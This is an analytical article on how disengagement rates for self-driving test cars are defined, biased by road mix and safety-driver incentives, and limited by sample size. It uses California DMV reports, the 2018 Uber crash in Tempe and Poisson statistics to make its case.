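A disengagement rate depends on which miles count as well as which events, because excluding miles also excludes any disengagements that happened in them. In California, the largest exempt group was commercial driving. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Waymo's last disengagement report covered 3,346,708 test miles over a whole year. If the September rides averaged 2.2 miles each, they would cover about as many miles as that full year of reported testing, not counting the empty miles between trips, which make up nearly half of the total.

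Driver-assistance systems were also exempt. Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in California for 2017, saying that it tested its technology in "shadow" mode by collecting data from customers' cars during normal driving. It later sold a feature called Full Self-Driving Beta, which steered, braked and changed lanes on city streets, but told the government that it was a driver-assistance system because the driver had to supervise it.

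Templeton thought this was true only up to a point, since almost every company testing in California also had a person supervising the car. Uber had once made the same argument, and the DMV had forced it to give in. As Templeton recounts it, the department's test was the kind of system the company was trying to build, regardless of supervision. Templeton, who had the Tesla feature in his own car, guessed in 2022 that its miles per intervention would be among the poorer figures in the state. He couldn't check, because nobody could tell which of the customers' interventions were necessary.

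The California DMV's 2026 rules move toward the argument the department used against Uber. They define an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal" of driving at Level 3 or above. To decide whether a car fits, the department may use any relevant information, including company demonstrations and reports from other agencies and the press, so a company's own label does not settle the question. Systems that are in fact Level 2 remain outside the definition, and their drivers' interventions are not counted.

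### Help that leaves the self-driving mode on

A driverless car behind the same taco truck has no driver to steer around it. It can ask a remote assistant, who might confirm that the truck is parked and suggest going around. The planner had the same difficulty, but the old reports would not have included a disengagement.

Replacing safety drivers with remote assistants can remove a whole class of takeovers from the data. According to Templeton, Cruise reported no disengagements in about 6,400 miles driven without a safety driver in one year. He thought this was good news, but pointed out that without a safety driver, only a stop order from the remote operations centre or the software's own failure notice could count as a disengagement.

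Waymo gave its most detailed account of remote assistance in February 2026. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo says that the agents answer specific requests from the car and that the system can use or reject their advice. It did not disclose how often the cars make these requests.

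If each agent helps one car at a time, no more than 70 of the 3,000 cars, or 2.3 percent, can be getting help at any moment. That supports Waymo's claim that its software does nearly all the driving. But the staffing figure doesn't show how many requests the cars make. If a request took 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a break could answer 8,400 an hour, or nearly three per car. The real number could be a small fraction of that. To judge the planner, the natural replacement for the disengagement rate would be the number of requests per 1,000 miles, with the reasons for them, but no California rule requires companies to report it.

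The California DMV's draft rules required a permit for each remote assistant, but the DMV dropped this requirement after companies objected that assistants do not drive. Remote drivers, who brake and steer the car in real time from elsewhere, do need a permit. However, they are not "test drivers" under the rules, because a test driver has to be physically in the driver's seat, so a takeover by a remote driver does not count as a system failure. It may count as an immobilisation, but only if the car was stuck in a traffic lane.

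### What the 2026 wording settles

The department later described the old rule as covering any deactivation, but the rule's text was narrower, and so was the reporting practice of Waymo, the largest company. If Waymo's cars in California had deactivations about as often as its cars in Phoenix, reporting all of them would have produced a 2019 figure of a few hundred miles per disengagement, not the published 13,219. The department's description fits Nvidia's reports and the early part of Apple's year much better than Waymo's or Cruise's reports.

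The table applies the different wordings to six events.

| Event | Old rule, by its text | Old rule, as the DMV described it in 2026 | New rule on system failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver ends a shift | no | yes | no |
| Driver brakes out of unease after the planner has begun to slow | probably not | yes | no |
| Car waits behind a parked truck until the driver steers around it | disputed; Cruise left it out | yes | depends on "inhibited" |
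| Planner brakes too late and the driver steps in | yes | yes | depends on "malfunction" |
| Alarm for a lost radar signal, driver takes the wheel | yes | yes | yes |
| Remote assistant advises a stuck car | no | no | no |

The new rule requires companies to report a failure whatever a simulated replay predicts, so they cannot use replays to shorten the list. If the radar drops out and the driver takes over, for example, the company must report it even if a replay shows that the car would have stopped safely using its cameras. The decision to report therefore does not depend on models of other road users, which outsiders cannot inspect. However, a harmless failure counts the same as one that would have ended in a crash, though the written explanation may help to tell them apart.

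But the clause applies only to system failures, and the company first decides whether an event was one. In the case of the planner that brakes too late, an engineer could replay the event in simulation, see the car stop 2 metres short of the one ahead, and conclude that the system was driving reliably and there was no failure to report. The clause's wording doesn't clearly rule this out.

The definition can be read narrowly or broadly. On a narrow reading, which stresses "malfunction", GM's answer about the taco truck holds up, since a system that works as intended has not malfunctioned. On a broad reading, which stresses "degraded or inhibited", a car stuck behind a lunch queue fairly plainly qualifies. The list of permitted causes favours the broad reading, because it includes construction, weather and other road users, and the DMV would hardly need those categories if it meant only broken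 parts and crashed software.

The department can ask for up to 30 seconds of data from before a reported failure, including the system's braking and steering commands. These data would be excellent evidence that a planner brakes late. The department can also question a company about other incidents on public roads, but only if it knows about them, and a takeover that ends without a crash usually leaves no public record.

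Companies have a reason to prefer the narrow reading. A company that applies to expand its driverless testing, for example to new areas or longer hours, must report its system failures from the previous year. The DMV will use them to assess how the cars have performed.

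## How do roads and safety drivers change the rate?

Even if every company agreed on which takeovers to report, their rates would not measure the planner alone. With the same planner, a safety driver takes over more often on a crowded street than on an empty highway, and on the same street a cautious driver takes over more often than a relaxed one.

### Two versions on two kinds of road

A company tests two versions of its planner, A and B. Each drives 100,000 miles with equally cautious safety drivers, but A drives mostly in the city and B mostly on the highway.

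| Road | Version A: disengagements | Version A: miles per disengagement | Version B: disengagements | Version B: miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 90 in 90,000 miles | 1,000 | 12 in 10,000 miles | 833 |
| Highway | 1 in 10,000 miles | 10,000 | 11 in 90,000 miles | 8,182 |
| Both | 91 in 100,000 miles | 1,099 | 23 in 100,000 miles | 4,348 |

Version B is worse on both kinds of road, yet a newspaper that printed only the totals would rank it almost four times as good as A. (With so few events, chance alone could produce the gap on each road, but for this example take the rates as exact.)

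Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. With either version, a disengagement is about ten times as likely on a city mile as on a highway mile, and A drove nine times as many city miles as B. If A had driven B's mix of roads, it would have had 10 disengagements in the city and 9 on the highway, or one every 5,263 miles. The company could make A's figure almost five times as good without changing the software, by shifting its test driving from the city to the highway to match B's mix.

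Shifting miles between two kinds of road can never change the overall rate by more than the ratio between the two roads' own rates, which here is ten. Lampinen, in *Beyond disengagements and miles*, gives 2019 rates per 1,000 miles of 0.076 for Waymo, 0.082 for Cruise and 38.8 for the ride-hailing company Lyft, and asks whether Lyft's cars were therefore less safe. Lyft's rate was about 510 times Waymo's, which roads alone can hardly explain. But companies also choose which takeovers to report, and Waymo's two ways of counting in 2019 differed by a factor of at least 58. Combined with a ninefold difference in roads, that would produce a gap of more than 500 times. Nobody has shown that anything like this happened, and Lyft's system was probably much less mature. The gap between Waymo and Cruise is so small that a slightly different choice of streets could have reversed it.

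The conditions in which a company tests also change over time. On the blog Safe Autonomy, Philip Koopman, a researcher in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, imagines the week in which a company starts testing in rain. Its disengagement rate would probably go up, even though the company may be making excellent progress. The software varies too. Fenwick quotes the radio reporter Jack Stewart on a company that tries a new and buggy build near its Californian headquarters while it runs a smooth commercial service in Arizona. Because the company files no reports in Arizona, outsiders see only the buggy build's disengagements.

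### The safety driver's threshold

A safety driver has to decide whether to take over before knowing whether the planner will cope. Let p be the probability that it won't, F the small harm from a needless takeover (a jolt, some lost test data, an annoyed motorist behind), and M the large harm from failing to take over when the planner fails. The expected harm is (1 − p)F from taking over and pM from waiting, so the driver should take over whenever p is greater than F / (F + M). If M is 99 times F, the threshold is 1 percent. On average, 99 of every 100 takeovers at exactly that threshold will be needless, even though each was the right decision given what the driver knew.

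Suppose the driver's managers dislike disengagements, so the driver attaches an extra penalty D to each one logged. The threshold rises to (F + D) / (F + M). Drivers don't actually calculate this, but the pressure pushes their threshold up all the same.

Suppose a planner gives its driver 100 uneasy moments in 10,000 miles. The chance of failure is 2 percent in 60 of them, 10 percent in 30, and 50 percent in the other 10. The planner is the same in every row of this table.

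| Extra cost D of a logged takeover | Threshold | Takeovers | Miles per disengagement | Expected failures with no takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 times F | 5% | 40 | 250 | 1.2 |
| 19 times F | 20% | 10 | 1,000 | 4.2 |

The pressure improves the published figure tenfold and means the safety driver doesn't intervene in about four failures. Not all of those would end in a crash, since other road users can brake or swerve, but the driver is there so that nobody has to rely on them to do so.

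Waiting also leaves less room to brake. In the cut-in from the opening section, the gap is 15 metres and closes at 5 metres per second, and a driver who brakes at once needs only 0.8 metres per second squared. If the planner does nothing, the driver might wait one second to see whether it will brake, then take another 0.84 seconds to act (the average response to an alarm in Google's first report). The gap is then 5.8 metres and the car has to brake at about 2.2 metres per second squared, which is still comfortable. If the driver waits two seconds and then takes the same 0.84 seconds to act, the gap is 0.8 metres and the car would need almost 16 metres per second squared, more than an ordinary car's brakes can deliver. In most such moments the planner does brake during the wait and the driver logs nothing, so an instruction to wait lowers the count.

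Many takeovers have little to do with danger. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise and its chief technology officer at the time, wrote that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other motorists, or in a situation the car could have handled. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, he compared this to a back-seat passenger's urge to grab the wheel. The number of courtesy takeovers depends on the traffic and on how courteous a company trains its drivers to be. In a 2019 article on Robohub, a robotics site, Brad Templeton wrote that companies train safety drivers to disengage if they feel at all uncomfortable, which corresponds to a very low threshold in the model.

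There is some first-hand evidence of the opposite pressure. HackerNoon's *Why miles per disengagement misses the point as an autonomous vehicle* gives a truck developer's account of a safety driver who, without being told to, held back from disengaging to help the company, and whose miles per disengagement rose. This is one anecdote from a company arguing for a position, but it fits the model rather well.

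### Noisy, unfair, or harmful

For several years the companies readily quoted their own rates. In February, Waymo (2019) announced that its rate had halved in a year to 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles, and wrote that the reports helped the state understand how well a self-driving car was doing its job. A year later, Reuters' *Waymo joins critics of California's self-driving data reports* reported that the company had tweeted that the metric offered no relevant insights and did not distinguish Waymo from its competitors. Waymo's rate had improved again by then, so a bad year doesn't explain the change of mind, but Cruise had almost caught up.

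Vogt had published his own criticism in January 2020. Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and now ran the self-driving company Aurora, followed a week later. VentureBeat (2020) also names the head of the self-driving project at the Russian company Yandex as a critic. Koopman and Templeton, who had no test fleets to defend, wanted California to stop collecting the reports altogether.

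These critics made three different claims, and some have better evidence than others. One is that the metric is noisy because it changes for reasons unrelated to the planner, such as a driver's nervousness or courtesy. This noise is real, but it is the easiest of the three problems to manage. A company can sort its takeovers by reason, and the differences between nervous and relaxed drivers partly cancel out in a large group.

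Another objection is that the metric is unfair between companies. Differences in roads bias the comparison in a consistent direction, so more miles don't remove the error. Vogt compared the difference between wide suburban roads and a chaotic city to that between the easiest and hardest ski slopes. Urmson wrote on Aurora's blog that rates from an empty highway and a dense urban area were not comparable. The two-version example shows that they are right about the arithmetic. But Vogt's company, Cruise, tested on difficult streets in San Francisco and had a commercial interest in making this argument. The objection also applies much less to one company that drives the same streets year after year.

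The remaining claim is that publishing the rate makes testing worse, and it would hold even if the count were precise and every company drove identical roads. The claim has a serious form and a mild one, in which the testing is uninformative but hurts nobody. Vogt made the mild claim, complaining that companies choose demonstration routes without cyclists or pedestrians and limit the manoeuvres their cars attempt. Fenwick similarly argued that the reports discourage any test that would need many takeovers, however safe, and make a company that relies on simulation look unprepared because it drives fewer road miles.

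Koopman argued that the metric penalises a company for telling its drivers to be extra quick to take over, so a company competing for funding will be tempted to let borderline cases go. He describes a test car about to run a red light late at night. The safety driver, who has heard that the numbers must look good, sees no cross traffic and lets the car go through, so the company logs no disengagement even though its planner ran a red light. Templeton took the same position in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019). He thought the state should measure how safely companies test, not how good their prototypes are, and that the existing metric was pushing them towards practices that might be unsafe.

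Koopman says his red light is hypothetical, and he was careful not to accuse anyone of doing this on purpose. Events on California's roads give the charge little support. In 2022, Templeton wrote on 4brad that the safety-driver system was working very well and that accidents were extremely rare. If companies were telling their drivers to hold back, it wasn't showing up as crashes, although crashes with a safety driver aboard are so few that a moderate rise would be hard to see. Templeton still wanted companies to tell their drivers to disengage at anything scary, with no penalty for caution.

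### The only public figure

Defenders of the disengagement data answered that outsiders had nothing else. Other states where companies tested, including Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, required no such disclosure, and AECCafe's *Latest California Autonomous Vehicle “Disengagement Reports” Show Robot Cars Not Safe* quotes Consumer Watchdog's representative as saying that the public had "no idea what's happening" there. Fenwick, who criticized the metric, agreed that the public had little to go on, since companies released footage of controlled demonstrations and their safety reports often read like promotional material. The Robot Report called the disengagement data the best information available. Koopman conceded that it was the only public measure of progress, but still considered it a bad one. Even Vogt granted that the data gave the public a sense of what was happening, according to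 GM Authority's *GM Cruise Co-Founder and CTO Kyle Vogt Says It's Time for New* (2020).

That is a good answer to the charges of noise and unfairness. A poor measurement is better than none if readers know how poor it is, and a gap as large as Lyft's should at least prompt questions. The companies also undercut their criticism by publicizing their figures. A year after Vogt's post, Cruise announced that it had averaged more than 60,000 miles between reportable disengagements in the second half of 2020, with none in the last three months.

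The lack of any other number is a much weaker answer to Koopman's charge that the count encourages drivers to wait before taking over. If it does, having no other number makes the count matter more. It is unclear how much of the pressure on drivers comes from publication, since a company can also pressure them with a number it never publishes.

### Uber in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. Uber had no duty to publish disengagements from its testing in Arizona. The fullest account of the crash is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

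The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and it discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it could not predict that she was crossing. It did not determine that she was in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed.

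Uber had limited the car's braking in several ways:

- The software defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency it held back from braking for one second, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the driver took over. It gave the driver no alert during that second.
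- If a collision was still coming after the second had passed, the car braked to its limit only if that would avoid the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually.
- The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off whenever Uber's system was driving.

Uber told the investigators that it had added the one-second pause because it worried about false alarms, which would have made the car brake violently and needlessly. That was a reasonable fear. Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode in the previous year and a half, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though in its account the NTSB doesn't attribute these to needless braking. Both companies said that the Volvo system's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and that the brakes had no rule for choosing between two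 sets of commands.

The restrictions mattered a great deal. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its own system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three, compared with 39 in the actual crash. Removing only the one-second pause would have helped much less. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had braked immediately, but within Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 miles per hour.

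All of this made the safety driver the main protection in an emergency. Uber expected the driver to take over only when a collision was imminent, not when the software had made an error or misclassified an object. In practice the threshold was probably lower. After a takeover, the car's tablet offered one button for potentially hazardous situations and another for harmless but odd behaviour by the car, so Uber foresaw takeovers of both kinds.

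The driver that night was streaming a television show on her phone and had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for weak oversight and for not guarding against complacency. In late 2017 Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2018) reports that it did so despite some employees' safety concerns.

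According to the research on complacency that the NTSB cites, people are worse at noticing a machine's failures when the failures are rare, so a falling takeover rate can overstate how much a planner has improved. The invented planner from the opening section has 2 dangerous moments per 1,000 miles, and its driver catches 90 percent of them, so 1.8 end in a takeover and 0.2 go unanswered. Suppose a new version halves the dangerous moments, and the driver, who now sees fewer failures, catches only 60 percent of them. Then 0.6 end in a takeover and 0.4 go unanswered. Necessary takeovers have fallen by two-thirds, although the planner is only twice as good, and unanswered dangers have doubled.

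The log of the fatal trip has two disengagements, each of which adds one to a disengagement count. The system caused the first 19 minutes before the crash, when it alerted the driver and she took the wheel three seconds later. The second came 0.02 seconds before impact, when she began to steer.

It is harder to establish how much pressure there was to keep interventions down. *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayshi, 2018), which drew on 100 pages of company documents, reported that Uber was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention, while Waymo's cars in California averaged nearly 5,600. This comparison overstates the gap, because Waymo's figure covered only reportable takeovers. Its average for all disengagements was 226 miles or fewer in Phoenix in 2019. On that basis the gap shrinks from a factor of about 430 to 17 at most, though the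 years differ and Uber may have defined an intervention differently.

IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* describes earlier documents in which Uber tracked three other measures: miles per intervention, miles per takeover that averted possible harm, and miles per "bad experience", which included harsh braking. Suppressing hard braking would directly improve the third measure, regardless of its effect on safety.

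Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the self-driving unit, and the Arizona team wanted to show him a trip without human intervention, according to the New York Times report as quoted by Boing Boing (2018). Employees told Business Insider that the emergency braking was turned off partly to impress him on that ride, which was planned for around April. In 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, Templeton describes a reported order that the car do no more than one stupid thing per demonstration, such as braking for an obstacle that wasn't there.

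The investigators' report gives only technical reasons for the braking restrictions and does not list pressure over interventions among the causes. The driver's pay did not obviously reward her for leaving the system alone either. She had received a performance award the previous quarter, but it was for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. A target and a hope for a flawless ride are fairly well documented. The claim that they shaped the braking design comes from unnamed employees, with some support from documents Business Insider saw. None of these accounts describes an order to safety drivers to hold back from intervening so that the target could be met.

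Uber's case therefore supports Koopman's concern about incentives but not his remedy, because ending California's reports would not have removed the pressure on Uber. Arizona published no such reports, and the pressure came from inside the company, through a target and a demonstration that decided the unit's future.

When Uber went back to public roads in December 2018, it had removed the one-second pause, let braking build up four times as fast, left the Volvo system on, and put a second person back in the car. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. But its cars now drove no faster than 25 miles per hour, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 miles per hour in Tempe.

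## How many miles does a rate need before it can be trusted?

Even if a company fixed its definition of a disengagement, drove the same streets every year and never changed its instructions to safety drivers, its count would still vary by chance. A small count can change by a large percentage this way.

### The count as a random number

If a planner's true rate is one disengagement per 50,000 miles and its fleet drives a million miles a year, the fleet will average 20 disengagements a year, but it could easily log 14 in one year and 27 in another. The company would then publish 71,000 miles per disengagement in the first year and 37,000 in the second, for the same software.

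Statisticians usually describe counts of disengagements or overrides with the Poisson distribution. It applies when every mile carries the same small chance of an event and one event doesn't change the chance of the next. The probability of exactly k events is e^(−μ) μ^k / k!, where μ is the expected number, the rate multiplied by the miles. The standard deviation, the typical spread around the average, is √μ. With 20 expected events, that is about 4.5, or 22 percent of the expected count. With 2,000, it is about 45, or 2 percent. The relative precision of a rate therefore depends on the number of events, and extra miles improve it only by producing more of them.

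The true rate is unknown, so an analyst has to estimate it from the count, usually with a 95 percent confidence interval. The upper end of the interval is the expected number of disengagements that would produce a count as low as the observed one only 2.5 percent of the time, and the lower end is the expected number that would produce a count as high equally rarely. For the 20 disengagements that Zoox reported in 2025, the interval is 12.2 to 30.9. Dividing Zoox's miles by each end gives a range of 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement.

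A common shortcut, the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root, would give 42,000 to 108,000, which is too favourable to Zoox. For counts under 30, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, points to the exact method. The table uses that method throughout. Its miles and counts come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026), which took them from the last disengagement reports.

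| Company and year | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,700 | 39,000 to 99,000 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,708 | 174 | 19,200 | 16,600 to 22,400 |
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 | 1,690 to 2,500 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 735 |

Chance is not a plausible explanation for Nuro's decline, because its disengagement rate in 2025 was between 2.5 and 4 times its rate in 2024. Waymo's decline since 2023 is less clear. Its miles per disengagement fell from about 22,900 to 19,200, but with 212 and 174 disengagements in the two years, chance could produce that difference even if the planner had not changed. The interval for the change in its disengagement rate runs from a slight decrease to a 46 percent increase.

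Consumer Watchdog also marks Zoox's 2025 figure as better than its 2024 figure. Zoox had only 20 disengagements in 2025. If it had driven the same distance in both years, it would have needed about 36 in 2024 for the drop to stand out from chance.

### No events at all

The Poisson model gives an upper limit on the disengagement rate even for a fleet with no disengagements. The probability of seeing no events is e^(−μ), where μ is the expected number of events, and it falls to 5 percent when μ is about 3. By this "rule of three", if a fleet drives n miles without an event, an analyst can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/n per mile.

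Cruise reported no disengagements in about 6,400 driverless miles, but by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as one every 2,100 miles.

The same logic applies to a passenger's impressions. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* describes five robotaxi rides in San Francisco, three with Waymo and one each with Zoox and Tesla, none of which had a major mistake. Even if all five had been with one company, they would only have ruled out, with 95 percent confidence, a rate of major mistakes above 45 percent of rides. (This figure comes from solving (1 − p)^5 = 0.05, because the rule of three is too rough for so few trials.) The writer reaches a similar conclusion, and expects that even 100 typical rides would have no mistakes.

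### What it costs to compare two versions

Most teams want to know whether the new version of their planner is better than the old one, and finding out takes far more driving than roughly estimating one rate. Suppose both versions drive the same distance on the same roads, and the old one has μ expected disengagements. If the new version's rate is r times the old version's, it has rμ expected disengagements.

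The difference between the two counts averages (1 − r)μ, with a standard deviation of √((1 + r)μ). By convention, a team claims a difference only when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard deviations. Two equal versions will then appear different 5 percent of the time. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real improvement. For a power of 80 percent, the average gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations. Setting (1 − r)μ equal to 2.8√((1 + r)μ) and solving for μ gives

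μ = 7.84 (1 + r) / (1 − r)².

If the new version's rate is 20 percent lower, r is 0.8 and μ is about 350. At Waymo's 2025 rate of one disengagement per 19,234 miles, the old version would have to drive about 6.8 million miles to collect that many disengagements. The new version would have to drive the same distance, and the two together would take about four years at the pace of Waymo's reported testing in 2025. Detecting a halved rate takes only 47 events under the old version, or about 900,000 miles.

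| Miles per disengagement, old version | Miles per version to detect a rate 20 percent lower | Miles per version to detect a halved rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (a small, early fleet) | 35,000 | 4,700 |
| 646 (Nuro, 2025) | 228,000 | 30,000 |
| 19,234 (Waymo, 2025) | 6.8 million | 900,000 |
| 60,682 (Zoox, 2025) | 21 million | 2.9 million |

Overrides give the small fleet in the first row an early signal, which was the reason for counting them, but most of that advantage is gone by the last row. A company whose cars seldom disengage can't use the count to check an ordinary software update, because it will have replaced that version long before the test is over.

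Treating the old version's rate as known exactly, and testing only the new version against it, cuts the distance needed for the 20 percent case from 6.8 million miles to 3 million. This is fair if the old version has driven many times as far as the new one. Otherwise, the old version's rate may be too high or too low by chance, and the test doesn't account for that.

### Software that changes during the year

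Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that software updates and changing environments can violate the Poisson model's assumptions of a constant rate and independent events. They still consider the model a useful approximation.

A confidence interval can mislead if the disengagement rate changes during the period it covers. Suppose that in one year a fleet drives a million miles with software that disengages every 10,000 miles, then a million with an update that disengages every 40,000. It logs about 125 disengagements in two million miles, or one every 16,000, with an interval of 13,400 to 19,200. That interval is correct for the yearly average, but both versions' true figures fall outside it, and the software now in the cars drives 2.5 times as far between disengagements as the published average.

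One remedy is to let the rate vary over time. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) does this for California's reports from December 2017 to November 2019, the first two years for which companies had to give the exact date of each disengagement. The data cover 479 disengagements in 482 cars from Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and Pony AI.

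They used a non-homogeneous Poisson process, a Poisson model whose rate can change over time. A car's expected number of events on a given day is the company's rate per 1,000 miles that day multiplied by the car's mileage in thousands. The reports gave only monthly mileage, so the team spread each month's miles evenly over its days. They fitted the rate first with three standard curves from software engineering, which describe how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. They also fitted it with a spline, which can follow almost any pattern. They judged a standard curve too simple where it strayed outside the spline's uncertainty band.

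The fitted rates fell for three of the companies. Waymo's went from near 0.1 per 1,000 miles to around 0.05, Cruise's from 0.2 to around 0.05, and Pony AI's from 10 to around 0.1. Zoox's stayed at about 0.6. Hong and colleagues concluded that the cars were becoming more reliable.

Pony AI's apparent hundredfold improvement is measured from a very small early sample. For the first 200 days, all its events came from two cars driving roughly 10 miles a day. The data also didn't include road type, speed or vehicle model, so a shift towards easier roads would have looked like better software.

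Extrapolating such curves is riskier still. Zhao and colleagues think that growth models help to track failures but that nobody should trust their predictions in advance, especially for software that is already very reliable. They cite an old study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. If self-driving software is similar, fixing the few common faults lowers the failure rate quickly, but fixing the many rare ones afterwards hardly changes it.

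### Disengagements that come in groups

Disengagements may also not be independent of one another. A badly marked construction site may cause the same planner to fail every time a car passes, and ten test cars on that route will log ten disengagements from one fault. Such a fault can persist for months on public roads. When the DMV barred Waymo from freeways, it cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Those cars were driverless and the incursions were not disengagements, but a safety driver would probably have had to take over repeatedly in the same places.

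If every fault produced exactly two disengagements, 174 events would carry only as much information as 87 independent ones. Analysts measure this clustering with the dispersion φ, the variance of the counts divided by the variance the Poisson model predicts. φ is 1 when the model holds and would be 2 in this example. The true standard error is √φ times the Poisson standard error.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalyzed the same 479 events and calculated φ from monthly totals. It was close to 1 for Cruise and Zoox, but 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI. With the wider errors, the declines for Cruise and Pony AI were still statistically significant, but Waymo's was not. They estimate that Waymo's rate fell 2.1 percent a month, or about 40 percent over two years, but the interval runs from a fall of about 70 percent to a rise of nearly 30 percent.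 They recommend that a company in Waymo's position keep monitoring and not report progress. Yili Hong is an author of both studies, so the later one partly corrects Hong's own earlier result.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the extra variance may come from clustered months, changes in the fleet or a shifting mix of routes, but they test none of these. The 2021 study looked for differences between individual cars and found almost none, which makes a cause that varied from month to month more likely. However, Waymo's cars averaged fewer than two events each, so only large differences between them could have been detected.

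If Waymo's 2025 disengagements were as clustered as those of 2017 to 2019, its interval would widen from 16,600–22,400 miles to about 15,600–23,800. The miles needed to detect a 20 percent improvement would double to almost 14 million for each version. Even with a φ of 3, Nuro's rate would have at least doubled between 2024 and 2025.

### Deaths

The same mathematics gives very long distances for deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate no higher than that. Kalra and Paddock calculate that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To show with 80 percent power that the cars had 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, the fleet would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Showing 5 percent fewer would take 215 billion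 miles. These are minimum figures, because the calculation treats the human rate as exactly known. Waymo's 2025 disengagement rate is about 4,800 times the death rate in human driving.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, estimated that millions of miles would typically be enough, not billions, though Sweden, where fatal crashes are already very rare, would need 1.9 billion. He criticised RAND's calculations, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for using the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Part of the disagreement is about the goal. Young tested against "Vision Zero", the aim of having no fatal crashes, whereas RAND's billions are for proving a modest improvement on human drivers. RAND's figure for a fleet with no deaths doesn't use the bell curve and is in the hundreds of millions.

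Waymo said that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of July 2026, according to Understanding Robots. This is almost exactly the distance in the zero-death calculation, but whether the calculation applies depends on which deaths count. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. The Dallas crash happened in August, after the period that the mileage covers. If the only deaths before then were the two in San Francisco and Arizona, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.7 deaths per 100 million miles, and the human rate of 1.09 is well inside it. Counting only deaths that Waymo caused would give zero, with an upper limit of 1.1, but comparing that with the human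 rate would favour Waymo, because the human rate includes every death, whoever was at fault.

Crashes of all kinds are frequent enough to give a clearer answer in fewer miles. A 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. That rate is 68 percent lower than human drivers', a gap large enough to detect easily. The institute cautioned against relying on its result for Austin, where Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than human drivers', because the sample there was small.

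### A narrow interval around an unclear event

More driving reduces the error that comes from chance, but it does not resolve disagreement over what to count. Waymo's broad count around Phoenix in 2019 includes more than 27,000 events, so the Poisson interval for its rate extends only about 1 percent on either side. Yet that rate is at least 58 times the one Waymo reported to California for the same year, and more testing would not have closed the gap.

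## Do fewer disengagements go with fewer crashes?

Override counts are a useful early signal of safety only if planners that are overridden less often also crash less. California collected both collision and disengagement reports, so researchers could compare them, though mostly for cars with a safety driver aboard.

### What the California data show

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, studied the first round of reports, which covered about 460,000 miles and ten crashes. They correlated each company's monthly crashes with its monthly miles and got a coefficient of 0.73. The running totals gave 0.98, but that means little, because two growing totals almost always correlate. They did not test crashes against disengagements. They found that months with more automatic disengagements also had more manual ones, and concluded that drivers who had seen the system fail trusted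 it less, but driving on harder streets in some months would produce the same pattern.

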